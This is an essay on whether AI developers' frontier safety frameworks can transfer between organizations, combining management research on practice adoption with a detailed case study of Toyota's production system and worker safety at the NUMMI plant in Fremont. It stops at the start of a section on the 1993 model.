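# Can safety practices transfer between AI organizations with different cultures?

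## What it means for a safety practice to transfer

A frontier safety framework is a set of published rules for how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and responds to what it finds. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Most of these companies are American. Some keep their models on their own servers, and others release them for download.

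An organization that adopts another's framework may or may not also adopt the working habits behind it, and people outside AI have asked about similar cases for decades. Research on moving management practices between countries grew in the 1980s, when Japanese carmakers opened factories in North America and tried to run them using methods they had developed at home. Much of the vocabulary from that research also applies to AI developers.

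An AI company can copy another's safety framework word for word without acquiring the people who know how to run the tests, or the staff's expectation that the chief executive will delay a launch over a bad result. Comparing the two documents would not show that these had failed to transfer.

### One model's path through a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. Following one imaginary model makes it easier to see how they fit together.

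Before training such a model, the company describes how it might lead to catastrophe. This description is called a threat model. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For biological weapons, the company might imagine someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill.

The next part is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two tiers. A model reaches the lower tier, High, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond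 what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model reaches the upper tier, Critical, if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development.

The company then has to find out which side of the line its model falls on. Testers may ask it questions written by experts, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens may still answer them if they are rephrased or if it gets a little extra training. Testers therefore have to try to draw out the model's full ability, and several frameworks commit developers to doing this. Companies usually test during training, before release and again afterwards.

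Suppose the imaginary model crosses the line. The company now has to protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who steals them has the model. It also has to control how people use the model, for instance by filtering questions and answers or limiting access. The company releases the model if these safeguards are good enough. Otherwise, it holds the release back, and under some frameworks it also stops development. Someone other than the team with the launch deadline should check all this, so the frameworks also provide for oversight, for example by a board or outside reviewers.

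Almost every step takes judgement. Microsoft, for example, says it uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Two companies with identical rules could test identical models and reach opposite decisions because their reviewers disagreed about how much help counts as "meaningful".

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. Once the weights are released, guarding them against theft serves no purpose. The developer can't enforce its filters on private copies or recall those copies later. A framework that suits a company running models on its own servers may therefore need rebuilding before it does the same job for a developer that releases its weights.

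### The cord, the rule and the belief

Toyota's factories have an *andon* (signal) cord. A worker who notices a problem pulls it to alert the team leader, and the assembly line stops if they can't solve the problem within 60 seconds. Traditional General Motors plants did not let workers stop the line. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) makes this comparison in a study of a Californian plant that the two companies owned jointly and Toyota ran.

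The cord is equipment that any factory could buy. The rules for pulling it become a practice once workers follow them day after day. *Practice adoption in MNCS* (Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2026) defines a practice as the "routine use of knowledge for conducting a particular function", and a practice grows out of an organization's history and people.

A management system is wider than a single practice. It includes the linked practices by which a company runs its work and the arrangements that sustain them, such as training, pay, and relations with unions and suppliers. The cord's usefulness depends on these links. Toyota keeps almost no stock between stages of production, so a fault in one place soon halts everything, and the company depends on workers who respond quickly and judge well when a problem is worth a stoppage. A plant that installed the cord and changed nothing else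 would have much less reason to use it.

Organizational culture consists of the beliefs and expectations that people have picked up by working together and mostly take for granted. Stumpf's dissertation on moving practices between countries describes it as something like a product of shared learning. The belief that matters for the cord is that nobody will be punished for pulling it. A manual can state this, but a worker learns whether it is true by seeing what happened to the last person who stopped the line. Managers have expectations too. Before Toyota installed the cord in California, its managers argued over whether American workers would pull it whenever they wanted a break.

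An AI developer has counterparts to all of these. A test for biological knowledge is equipment. The practice is to run the test before each release and delay the release if the result is bad. A bonus scheme that rewards researchers only for launches is part of the management system and may work against the practice. Culture includes whether a researcher who finds a bad result a week before launch expects her colleagues to thank her or avoid her.

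### Three depths of transfer

An organization that takes up a practice from elsewhere may adopt it only on paper, which is called written adoption. Implementation means that people in the organization follow the practice's rules, which an observer can check from what they do. Internalization means that they value the practice and keep it up without prompting. Stumpf quotes the management scholar Tatiana Kostova, who says that the users of a fully established practice regard it as "how we do things here".

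The best-known test of these ideas is Kostova and Roth's *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations* (2002). They gathered data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 subsidiary locations in ten countries. Including ordinary employees was sensible because a manager who answers to headquarters has a reason to overstate compliance. A foreign subsidiary has to satisfy both headquarters and its host country, which Kostova and Roth call institutional duality. They expected adoption to depend on the host country's institutions and on the subsidiary's relations with its parent company, and the data broadly supported this model.

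"Institutions" here means the laws that help or hinder a practice, the shared knowledge that lets people interpret it correctly, and the social norms that favour it or don't. *Institutional profile, absorptive capacity and internalization of international joint venture foreign parent* (Ijose) measured all three in a survey of an oil and gas venture in Nigeria. Laws and norms were related to internalization as expected, but shared knowledge, surprisingly, was not. Formal training and assignments abroad were also associated with internalization. One venture in one country is limited evidence, but the result suggests that "national culture" should not be treated as a single quantity.

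Following a rule and valuing it seem to have different causes. Kunisch and colleagues examined 130 cases in which the headquarters of a European multinational told a unit in a subsidiary to adopt a practice. Formal coordination from headquarters and the local manager's self-confidence each separately influenced how closely the unit followed the rules. How much the unit came to value the practice depended more on how the manager's character combined with circumstances, including informal ties to headquarters and cultural distance from it. Kunisch and colleagues infer that units come to value a practice less through formal compliance than through local managers who make sense of it and champion it.

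Kostova and Roth use the term "ceremonial adoption" for cases where people follow a practice but don't value it. Other researchers use it more loosely. *Voluntary Standards and Ceremonial Adoption* (2023), a study of the LEED certificate for buildings, applies it to participants who accept a standard in principle and then change nothing. An AI company that fits the first sense runs every test on schedule while its staff regard the tests as paperwork. One that fits the second publishes a framework and runs no tests. The term can cover both companies, since neither values the practice, as long as the writer also states whether anyone follows the rules.

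Ceremonial adoption need not be cynical. Fushimi (2024), in *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, interviewed 39 people connected with two overseas offices of an Asian government's aid agency. One described a purchasing rule that required a bank guarantee before any prepayment, in a country where such guarantees existed but hardly anyone could meet the conditions for one. When rules from home conflicted with local conditions in this way, offices sometimes complied only on the surface, which protected them from blame at headquarters. This could continue for years and then end when the managers changed.

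A safety rule can still help when the people following it don't believe in it. A tester who thinks a required test is pointless will still catch a dangerous model if the test detects the danger. Obedience alone is weaker when nobody has listed the danger or when following the rule requires sacrifices, and that is when a company most needs its staff to care.

### Why practices stay where they are

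When a good practice fails to spread, people usually blame unwillingness. They say the unit that has the practice guards it and the unit that needs it rejects anything invented elsewhere. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) tested this explanation inside eight large companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente.

Szulanski studied 122 transfers of 38 practices. Questionnaires for each transfer went to the source (the unit that already had the practice), the recipient and a third party who had watched, and 271 were returned. They covered nine possible barriers and the difficulties at each stage, from the decision to transfer through first use to settled routine. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which weights the barrier measures and the difficulty measures so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The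 sums correlated at 0.87. A barrier with a larger weight contributes more to this correlation.

The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, just over 0.5. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of new knowledge, take it in and apply it, and it depends mostly on what the recipient already knows. Causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about which parts of a practice produce its results, had a weight of 0.34, and a distant and laborious relationship between source and recipient had 0.33. Lack of motivation, which managers usually blame, had much lower weights, at 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

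Contrary to expectation, recipients that were poor at making knowledge routine had less trouble with transfer. Szulanski suggests that a unit that is good at keeping routines also keeps its old ones, and has to unlearn them first. An AI company with a fast, well-drilled release process might have the same problem with a framework that requires it to wait.

Gaps in the answers left Szulanski with only 87 questionnaires for the main analysis, although a second run with 142 ranked the same barriers highest. The study shows correlation and can't establish cause. Abandoned transfers were hard to find, so the sample leans towards those that survived, and unwillingness may well have ended some of the others. Each transfer also took place within a single company, where secrecy and the law are smaller obstacles than they are between rivals.

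Even so, the finding changes what to look for when a framework spreads. A company may want to test for biological risk but have no biologists who can design the test. Causal ambiguity may be worse for AI than for most of the practices Szulanski studied, because nobody has observed the catastrophes that frameworks address. If a developer has had no disaster so far, the reason could be its thresholds, its evaluators or luck, so a company that copies its framework can't tell what it needs to reproduce.

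### Two predictions about moving a system abroad

Japanese car factories in North America gave scholars an unusual natural experiment, and Adler and colleagues describe two kinds of prediction about them. The first was that companies everywhere face much the same problems, so the best way to build cars in Japan is also the best way in California. The second was that lean production, the general name for systems modelled on Toyota's, is a complex social arrangement that works only where it fits the surrounding institutions and culture. A factory abroad would either come to resemble its American neighbours or perform badly.

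The first view would have strong evidence if a plant in a very different society copied the system closely, left local arrangements unchanged and matched the original plant's results. The second view would gain support if close copies did worse abroad than at home and recovered once managers changed the arrangements around them. Managers might use a functional equivalent, which is a local arrangement that does the same job as the original practice in another form.

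Adler and colleagues report that factories of this kind typically end up as hybrids of home and host practices, so both camps can cite them as evidence. A hybrid is more informative if we ask which parts transferred unchanged and which needed a local substitute.

Researchers disagree about how much a recipient should alter a practice. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adaptation made transfers across borders harder in their data on 122 transfers, though they had expected it to help. This gives some support to copying closely first and adjusting later, but recipients may also have adapted more where they were already in trouble. Stumpf's case supports adapting more freely. A German company took a practice to car dealerships in Spain, where coaches were free to adapt it, and Stumpf says this freedom helped them make the practice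 their own. The Spanish dealers welcomed its team-based approach, which staff in Germany had worried would be rejected because so many people in the German car trade worked alone. A practice can evidently suit its new setting better than its old one, and the people who send it may misjudge which parts will cause offence.

Comparing published frameworks can't settle which of the two views is right. If a South Korean company's framework reads like an American one, a believer in universal best practice will take this as convergence, while a sceptic will say the company adopted it for show. Harzing and Sorge suggest that organizations in different countries may also grow alike because they are subject to the same rules, as AI developers increasingly are. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds, and the European Union's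 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk.

Differences between documents can also mislead. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. One of the other four companies might still stop a dangerous project through an ordinary board decision, and one of the eight might never apply its conditions.

The Californian bill sets separate duties to write a framework, implement it and comply with it. Implementation leaves evidence outside the document, such as the dates of tests and releases, the safeguards in force on launch day, or a delayed launch. Internalization is harder to observe. Staff accounts help, especially from those who had bad news to report, as does tracking what happens to the practice after the people who introduced it leave or the outside pressure eases.

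## NUMMI: Toyota's production system in a former General Motors plant

General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. It was one of the company's worst plants for quality and productivity, and its managers had fought the local branch of the United Auto Workers (UAW) for most of the plant's twenty years. Production resumed in December 1984 under New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota that Toyota ran.

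GM wanted a small car to sell and a close look at Toyota's methods. Toyota was under political pressure to build cars in the United States and had little experience with American workers or suppliers. The case is useful because the new venture kept GM's building, its union and many of its workers, so the change in management system is easier to isolate than usual.

### Who came back

Toyota at first hoped to avoid the UAW, but GM offered no other site and thought it politically impossible to reopen Fremont without the union. In September 1983 the union agreed to support Toyota's production system, and the company agreed to recognize the union, pay the going rate and hire most of its workers from among those GM had laid off. Bruce Lee, the UAW's western regional director, appointed the old plant's bargaining committee to represent the new workforce because otherwise, he said, its members would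 have been across the street "pitchin' firebombs at the place". His account appears in *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* (Wilms, Hardcastle and Zell, 1994), whose five-person research team worked on the assembly line for four months.

Most of NUMMI's early workers had worked at GM-Fremont. Adler and colleagues report that, among the 1,200 people employed when production began, 99 percent of the production workers and 75 percent of the skilled tradespeople came from the old plant. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) puts the share at about 85 percent of all 2,200 hourly workers hired over the first 20 months. The figures are compatible because the second includes later recruits.

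John Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983 to help design the training, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture* that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year with "the exact same workers". This slightly overstates the continuity, because GM laid off 5,700 people when it closed the plant and only about a third of them came back. Some 2,500 had taken jobs at other GM plants.

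About 3,200 former workers applied to NUMMI, which put every applicant through three days of tests. According to Wilms and colleagues, the company rejected only about 300 of them outright, for unusually poor work records or for drug or alcohol problems, and it hired former strike leaders. This is evidence against the belief, common at GM, that the tests had weeded out the troublemakers. It is more plausible that the workers selected themselves. Anyone who had found good work elsewhere had no reason to apply, so the people who returned probably needed the job more than those who didn't.

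### Before and after

Adler takes the productivity and quality figures below from John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer who compared four plants in 1986. In a chapter of the book *Lean Work*, MacDuffie and Pil (1995) describe how his comparison grew into a large international study. Takaoka is the Toyota plant in Japan that NUMMI was modelled on.

| Measure | GM-Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
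| Hours of labour per car, unadjusted | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index (higher is better) | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Absence | 20–25% | 2–4% | – |
| New formal grievances | about 50 every two weeks | about 50 a year | – |

Part of the productivity gain came from building a car that was easier to assemble. NUMMI's first model, the Chevrolet Nova, was a version of the Toyota Corolla. In a longer account for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes lean production, Shook admits that the Nova "practically assembled itself" compared with the workers' previous cars. A comparable GM plant needed 96 percent more hours per car than NUMMI, or 57 percent more after Krafcik adjusted for differences such as car size and the number of welds.

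The comparison with Takaoka is better evidence about transfer, because the two plants built nearly the same car by the same methods in different countries. After Krafcik's adjustments, NUMMI needed 9 percent more labour than Takaoka, though NUMMI's workers were about ten years older on average.

Sources disagree about the number of grievances, which are formal complaints against management under the union contract. Adler says that over 700 were unresolved when GM-Fremont closed, a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the Lean Enterprise Institute gives 800, and Wilms and colleagues give more than 6,000. None of them explains the difference. At the old rate of filing, 700 or 800 grievances would have been about half a year's worth, and 6,000 more than four years' worth. Sources also disagree about the new plant. Adler and colleagues report about 50 new grievances a year at first, while Adler's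 earlier paper reports a total of about 30 in the first four years.

The fall in grievances was huge whichever figures are right, but it overstates how much workers' feelings changed. A NUMMI worker with a complaint went first to a union coordinator on the shop floor, then to a full-time union representative and someone from the company's labour relations department. The complaint became a written grievance only if they all failed to resolve it. This procedure would have reduced the number of formal grievances even if workers had been just as unhappy as before.

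NUMMI charged a worker with an offence after three absences within 90 days, whatever the reason, and four offences in a year could lead to dismissal. It dismissed over 80 people for absence in its first few years.

### What Toyota copied and what it changed

Toyota's managers did not know which of their policies had made the company successful, let alone which would work at NUMMI. Szulanski calls this causal ambiguity, and here it affected Toyota, the source of the practice, as well as NUMMI, the recipient. According to Adler and colleagues, Toyota responded by copying the production system as faithfully as possible and letting NUMMI adapt everything else, provided the adaptations supported production.

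Standardized work was at the centre of the production system. Members of a team timed each other with stopwatches, picked the best way of doing a job, broke it into small steps and tried to improve each one. They compared the result with the other shift's and wrote down a single method, which everyone followed to the second until the team agreed on a better one. Under *kaizen*, or continuous improvement, workers learned a six-step method for solving problems, and the company encouraged a steady flow of small suggestions.

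Parts moved through the plant under a card system called *kanban*. A department made more parts only when the next department sent a card requesting them, so little stock built up. Managers also levelled the production schedule by planning output over several months and mixing models evenly through the day. If sales fell, they slowed the line slightly instead of laying off a shift, as a traditional American plant would have.

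These practices depend on each other. A team can't keep to a method timed in seconds if the schedule changes every week. A fault is easier to see when everyone does the job the same way. Joel Smith, the UAW official responsible for the plant, told Adler that visitors tended to seize on one feature and think they had found the key.

Toyota brought its work organization to NUMMI nearly unmodified, but it changed its labour relations a great deal. *Against the Current*, a socialist magazine, overstated the similarity when it wrote in 1987 that Toyota had brought over an "unmodified version" of both.

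Toyota's commitment to lifelong jobs was mostly unspoken in Japan, but at NUMMI it went into the union contract. The company promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival. Before any layoffs, it would cut managers' pay and take back work from outside contractors. In return, the union gave up a GM fund that topped up the income of laid-off workers.

Toyota's pay system also changed at NUMMI. In Japan, a Toyota worker's wage depended on skill, age, the department's results and a supervisor's assessment. American unions had long opposed pay based on a supervisor's opinion, so NUMMI paid its production workers a single rate, close to what other American carmakers paid, with a lower rate for new recruits. It also replaced the old plant's more than 80 job classifications for production workers with one.

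The union's role differed from that of unions in Japan and in the United States. It gave up the right to strike over work standards and over health and safety. The company had to consult it on the pace of work and major investments, which American managers normally decided alone. Disputes could still go to an outside arbitrator, as in most American contracts.

Some features that visitors took for Japanese were made for Americans. Toyota's own publications seldom listed the "team concept" as part of the production system, because in Japan people took small work groups for granted. The company worried that individualistic Americans would dislike such groups, so it borrowed the appeal of sports teams. Slaughter (1990), in *Management by Stress*, more critically calls the word "team" a "sweetener". Rotating workers between jobs during the day was also rare in Toyota's Japanese plants. Kan Higashi,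 NUMMI's second president, told Wilms and colleagues that he introduced the shared cafeteria, open offices and unreserved parking out of necessity, and that nobody would find such arrangements in Japan.

NUMMI even changed who analysed jobs for standardized work. A manager there told Adler that in Japan the team leader usually did this, and that it worked because workers trusted their leaders. In Fremont, with its history of conflict over time studies, he thought it essential that the workers do it themselves.

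Adler and colleagues attribute the uneven pattern to differences in power. Nobody at Fremont could stop Toyota from transferring its production methods. American suppliers and managers had to change their expectations, but they were weak compared with Toyota. The UAW and California's workplace regulator were strong, and Toyota adapted most where it had to deal with them. This account helps correct explanations based on national culture, since Toyota changed its pay system at least partly because an organized group could insist on it.

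### The argument about the cord

Higashi recalled "heavy arguments" among Toyota's managers over the risk that Americans would abuse the andon cord. Shook, however, says that Toyota never questioned installing the cord and that the doubts came from GM. When GM people asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it. Higashi was more senior and may have heard arguments that Shook, a new recruit, did not.

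The fear was misplaced. Gary Convis, the head of manufacturing, estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and that the line was stopped for about 30 minutes a shift. After many pulls, the team leader fixed the problem before the line stopped.

Managers had more trouble with workers who did not pull the cord. Wilms and colleagues saw some team members avoid stopping the line out of old habit or for fear that they or their supervisors would be punished. Others pulled the cord to get the team leader's attention, then quickly pulled it again to cancel the stop. One manager said that when a shift had no downtime, he knew his people were "sending junk through".

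Bob Silva, a team leader and union dissident, blamed the managers. He told Adler that group leaders, the first level of management, would rush over to restart the line and sometimes leave without asking what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary. Still, workers had reason to be cautious, because before the closure, a worker who reported a missing bolt could expect the supervisor to tell him to let the car through. A company that adopts a rule for halting work may worry about false alarms when the bigger danger is that people won't report problems.

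### What came with the rules

Toyota relied on extensive in-person training as well as manuals. In the first couple of years, about 600 NUMMI employees, including everyone in a supervisory role, went to Japan for at least two weeks. They attended lectures and worked at the Takaoka plant alongside people doing the jobs they would later do at NUMMI. Wilms and colleagues put the cost at more than $3 million. Toyota's trainers also worked about 400 three-month stints in Fremont.

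Production workers received over 250 hours of training in their first six months, according to Adler and colleagues, while a typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 hours in the first year. The plant also increased production gradually, starting in December 1984 and not reaching full output on the first shift until October 1985. Higashi told one manager that he didn't care if the plant built only six cars a day, as long as they met the quality standard.

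Toyota was also in charge. In the early years, its own people ran departments such as quality control and production control, and they could keep to the system despite production pressure. Wilms and colleagues consider this control one of three conditions for the plant's success. Even so, some practices took time to adopt. NUMMI needed almost a year to adapt Toyota's consensus decision-making for its American managers, who were used to spending their departments' budgets as they saw fit and now had to get their colleagues' agreement first.

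Toyota then gradually reduced its help. It sent about 300 people for the first model launch in 1984, about 150 for the changeover in 1988, around 50 in 1992 and around 20 in 1996. Toyota's managers moved into advisory posts and Americans took over. Toyota did this partly to make the plant less dependent on its help, and partly because it had opened other plants abroad and couldn't spare the people.

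All this limits what the case can prove. Toyota was on site at NUMMI for over a decade, and a critic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* points out that it had spent decades developing the system in Japan. An organization that has only the published rules is in a very different position.

### The promise of job security

Many workers doubted the promise of no layoffs, and slow sales of the Nova soon tested it. During 1987 managers slowed the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78. By the middle of the slump the plant had 264 more workers than it needed.

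NUMMI laid off nobody. About 100 of the surplus workers prepared for the next model and worked on improvement projects. The company rotated workers through the other 164 places, so that everyone took a turn at 128 hours of training in subjects such as quality and problem-solving. When sales fell again in December, managers negotiated with the union and ordered a five-day shutdown that counted as holiday. They also asked workers to spend three more days off the line, as paid holiday or unpaid leave. Those with too little holiday left could do maintenance or stocktaking instead. Wilms and colleagues report that NUMMI cut production by 40 percent in March 1988, again without layoffs.

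Workers had reason to believe the promise because keeping it cost the company money for over a year, in a plant that had still not broken even in 1991. The promise also mattered for the production system because, as the plant's senior GM manager, Mark Hogan, pointed out, workers who expect an efficiency gain to eliminate someone's job will keep their ideas to themselves.

The job security had limits. One dissident complained that managers were pushing people into unpaid holidays. Parker and Slaughter (1989) make a stronger objection in *Management's "Ideal" Concept*: when the company protects its own workers by taking back work from contractors, the contractors' employees, who usually have no union, lose their jobs.

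### Two explanations from people who admired the plant

Shook says Toyota changed the culture at NUMMI by first changing what people did. He thinks companies usually go in the wrong order, trying to change what people believe and hoping that better behaviour will follow. His main example of Toyota's approach is the cord. Toyota showed each worker how to recognize a problem and what to do about it, and promised that a team leader would come to help within about a minute. Workers who pulled the cord and got help learned that it was safe to report problems.

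For contrast, Shook describes a plant near Detroit that he visited in 1995. A worker there fitted the wrong part and noticed at once, but the car had already moved on. He had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line, but he could guess that the response would be unwelcome. He did nothing, and Shook believes that only the two of them ever knew about the mistake. Urging the worker to care about quality would not have helped much.

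Shook's argument is convincing about the workers but overlooks the managers, who had to believe in the system enough to answer every pull of the cord. At NUMMI, the managers who supervised the line were either Toyota people or new to the plant, and Toyota had trained them. The case shows that new behaviour can change employees' beliefs when their managers already believe in the system, but not whether it can change the beliefs of managers.

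NUMMI controlled its workers' movements more tightly than GM ever had. A job at GM-Fremont kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every minute, compared with about 57 at NUMMI. Yet Adler found nobody who wanted to go back. His explanation is that people will accept strict rules if they help to write them.

The old plant had 82 industrial engineers to set work methods. Smith told Adler that an engineer would design a job in his office, the foreman would nod and then redesign it, and the worker would nod to the foreman and then do it his own way. GM had detailed standards on paper that nobody followed, which is the looser kind of ceremonial adoption. NUMMI had no such engineers. Its workers wrote the standards, knew the reasons for them and could get them changed. One team leader told Adler that he worked harder than before but went home less tired.

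Some workers described the plant differently. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, said he would never tell management that he had seconds to spare, because it would only give him more work. Lamar Huntzinger liked the idea of analysing his own job but said that the official method left out tasks he had to do, such as fetching parts. Silva complained that the young night shift set a pace that older workers couldn't match. Huntzinger's and Silva's complaints fit Adler's theory quite well, because both felt that others had written their rules. Romero's complaint is harder to reconcile with the theory, because he objects to the bargain itself.

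Adler interviewed only 16 people for this study, five of them senior managers, and he calls his conclusions provisional. If workers accepted the standards because they wrote them, as he argues, and in Japan team leaders usually wrote them, then part of what made the system acceptable in California was an adaptation of the Japanese practice.

### Fear and stress

A rival explanation is that the workers were afraid of losing their jobs again. They had been out of work for up to two years. At the end of 1983, 40 percent of the people GM had laid off at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40 percent. One NUMMI worker told Adler that they thought about the risk of closure every day.

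George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, had a good reply. He said that many other plants had closed and many workers had lost their jobs without any such improvement, and that the workers at Fremont would have gone back to their old ways if GM's old managers had returned. Shook argues similarly. Both argue that fear wasn't enough, but they don't show that Toyota could have improved the plant without it, and Wilms and colleagues themselves count the shutdown among the forces that made people willing to give up old beliefs.

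Parker and Slaughter, two labour writers, wrote the most thorough criticism of the plant, calling its system "management by stress". They ask readers to imagine an andon board with a light for each workstation that is green if all is well, yellow if the worker needs help and red if the line must stop. Traditional managers want every light green. Parker and Slaughter argue that under management by stress, an all-green board means the plant has workers or time to spare. Managers therefore speed up the line or remove workers until some lights turn yellow, then fix the weakest points and repeat the process.

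On this account, workers keep up because they face small punishments if they don't. NUMMI had no spare workers to cover absences, so when someone was missing the team leader filled in, and the rest of the team lost their helper and blamed the absent colleague. A worker who fell behind could pull the cord, but everyone could then see from the lights who was struggling. Parker and Slaughter tell of a woman at Mazda's plant in Michigan who pulled it several times in one day. The next day managers watched her with a video camera. She stopped pulling the cord, fell further behind and injured her ankle, and the managers told her it was her fault for not using it.

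Their account of the pressure is largely right, and several of NUMMI's supporters confirm the details. Rick Madrid, an enthusiastic team leader, also said he came to work because nobody was there to replace him, though he called this loyalty. It is less clear whether fear explains the rest. Internal surveys in 1991 found about 90 percent of workers satisfied with their jobs. Parker and Slaughter had argued in *Other Points of View* (1989) that people at such plants were afraid to speak openly. That is a fair reason to discount surveys and interviews, but it is harder to apply to what workers did. Over 70 percent of them made suggestions each year in the early period, for rewards of little value, and frightened people can satisfy an attendance rule without volunteering ideas. Managers did track participation, however, so pressure may have prompted some of the suggestions too.

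The slump is a further complication, because NUMMI ran well below capacity for much of its early life. Adler concedes that a sceptic could say the system had never faced a demanding schedule, and Silva said the real test would come when the cars started to sell.

Critics and admirers agree that Toyota's production system can work outside Japan. Slaughter, a critic, writes that the system was perfected in Japan but doesn't depend on anything particular to Japanese culture, and she objects that it transferred too well.

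### Later drift

The union split within two years of the plant's opening. A dissident group, the People's Caucus, accused the leadership of being too close to management and of failing to defend workers with injuries or overloaded jobs. The caucus won most of the local offices in 1991 and strengthened its position in 1994, when the union called a strike that lasted one hour, but it lost power in 1997. Its supporters wanted fairer promotions and a union that stood up to managers, though Lee said nobody was trying to throw the system out.

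Other signs of decline were small but consistent. Adler and colleagues report that the share of workers who made at least one suggestion a year fell from 94 percent in 1992 to 87 percent in 1996. The average number of suggestions per worker fell from 4.6 to 3.2, while workers at Toyota's Japanese plants commonly made over 40. Unscheduled absence rose from about 2.5 to about 3 percent. Some teams met less often, and workers complained of favouritism and of managers who asked for ideas and ignored them. Some said managers were "drifting back to traditional American habits" as the Toyota advisers left.

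NUMMI had also hired about 2,100 people since 1986, and many had no memory of GM-Fremont to compare it with. Younger workers gave the People's Caucus its winning margins in 1994. This suggests that some of the early enthusiasm came from the closure of GM-Fremont and the contrast between the old plant and NUMMI.

Quality and efficiency kept improving at NUMMI, inventories fell from about three days' supply to two, and the plant adopted Toyota practices that it had left out at the start, including quality circles in 1991 and a formal planning system in 1993. In the terms used earlier, implementation deepened while internalization slipped a little. The union contract grew from 96 pages in 1985 to 147 in 1994, as the two sides wrote down more of what they had once settled informally. The worst setback to trust came after a difficult model change in 1992, when injuries rose and the union called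 in the state's safety inspectors.

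## Worker safety at NUMMI

NUMMI built cars almost as well as Toyota's own plants did, but its workers got hurt about as often as those at an ordinary American car plant. The main problem was muscle and joint strain, which comes from repeating an awkward or forceful movement hundreds of times a shift. For most of its first decade, NUMMI was weak at ergonomics, the practice of designing jobs to prevent such injuries.

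Adler and colleagues compare the plant's record with unpublished figures from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rates below are recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 employee-years, or 100 people working a full year.

| Car plants | Recorded injuries and illnesses |
|---|---|
| Quarter of plants with the lowest rates, average, 1992 | 24.2 |
| All plants in NUMMI's size class, average, 1992 | 35.2 |
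| Quarter of plants with the highest rates, average, 1992 | 53.7 |
| NUMMI, for most of 1988–92 | 30 to 45 |

Plants differ a great deal in which injuries they record. Adler and colleagues think NUMMI's reporting was probably more complete than the average plant's, which would make its record look worse than it was, but they still call the record mediocre. The comparison also uses several years of data from NUMMI but only one year from other plants. NUMMI's lack of improvement is more telling than this comparison. The plant carried out four ergonomics evaluations between 1984 and 1993, but its injury rate stayed about level while its quality and efficiency kept rising.

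### Why strains went unnoticed

NUMMI's safety department had nine people for a workforce of 3,700, or about one for every 410 workers. All nine were generalists, and none had more than a few weeks of formal training in ergonomics. Toyota's plant in Kentucky had about 24 safety staff for around 6,000 workers, or one for every 250. At Takaoka in Japan, the ratio was five times NUMMI's, or about one for every 80. Takaoka's safety staff didn't usually have advanced degrees in ergonomics either, but they knew the plant's jobs and equipment well, and they could call in specialists from Toyota's headquarters nearby.

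NUMMI evaluated jobs with a method from Toyota that gave little weight to vibration and didn't highlight work done with extended joints or fine finger movements. Job rotation could have spread the strain, but NUMMI had not planned its rotations to do that, and the jobs within a small team may all strain the same shoulder.

Managers had priorities other than safety. Assistant managers were responsible for leading safety efforts on the shop floor, but a member of the safety department said they concentrated on "what they're being pounded on", which was quality and productivity. A union official said that the group leaders below them had no time for safety because the company employed so few of them. Some senior managers seemed more interested in catching the minority of workers who faked injuries than in fixing the jobs that caused real ones.

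This suspicion affected what workers reported. They had learned from using the andon cord that they could safely report a badly fitted part, but they felt less safe reporting a sore wrist. People at the plant expected each other to work through pain, and some put off seeing a doctor for fear of looking like shirkers. One worker said that "the company makes you feel like you're causing trouble". Workers diagnosed with repetitive strain were supposed to get lighter jobs, but there weren't enough of these, and some ended up back on the job that had hurt them.

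The union did little to make up for this. Its local branch had one health and safety representative, who was too busy with immediate accident hazards to address conditions that develop over months. The branch newspaper mentioned ergonomics four times between March 1986 and October 1992.

American carmakers had meanwhile moved ahead of NUMMI. By 1992 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had agreed to have at least two ergonomics representatives in their larger plants. Regulators had pushed them towards this. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, OSHA cited Chrysler's plant at Belvidere, Illinois, in 1988 for 13 alleged wilful violations involving repetitive strain. A year later OSHA, Chrysler and the UAW agreed on a settlement covering five assembly plants. GM also accepted an ergonomics programme in a settlement with OSHA, which required managers and union contacts at each covered plant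 to meet the agency's local directors by the end of March 1991.

NUMMI was a separate company with its own union contract, while the old GM-Fremont contract had been based on a national agreement with GM. The plant may therefore have missed improvements that it would have received automatically if it had stayed in the GM system.

### The 1993 model

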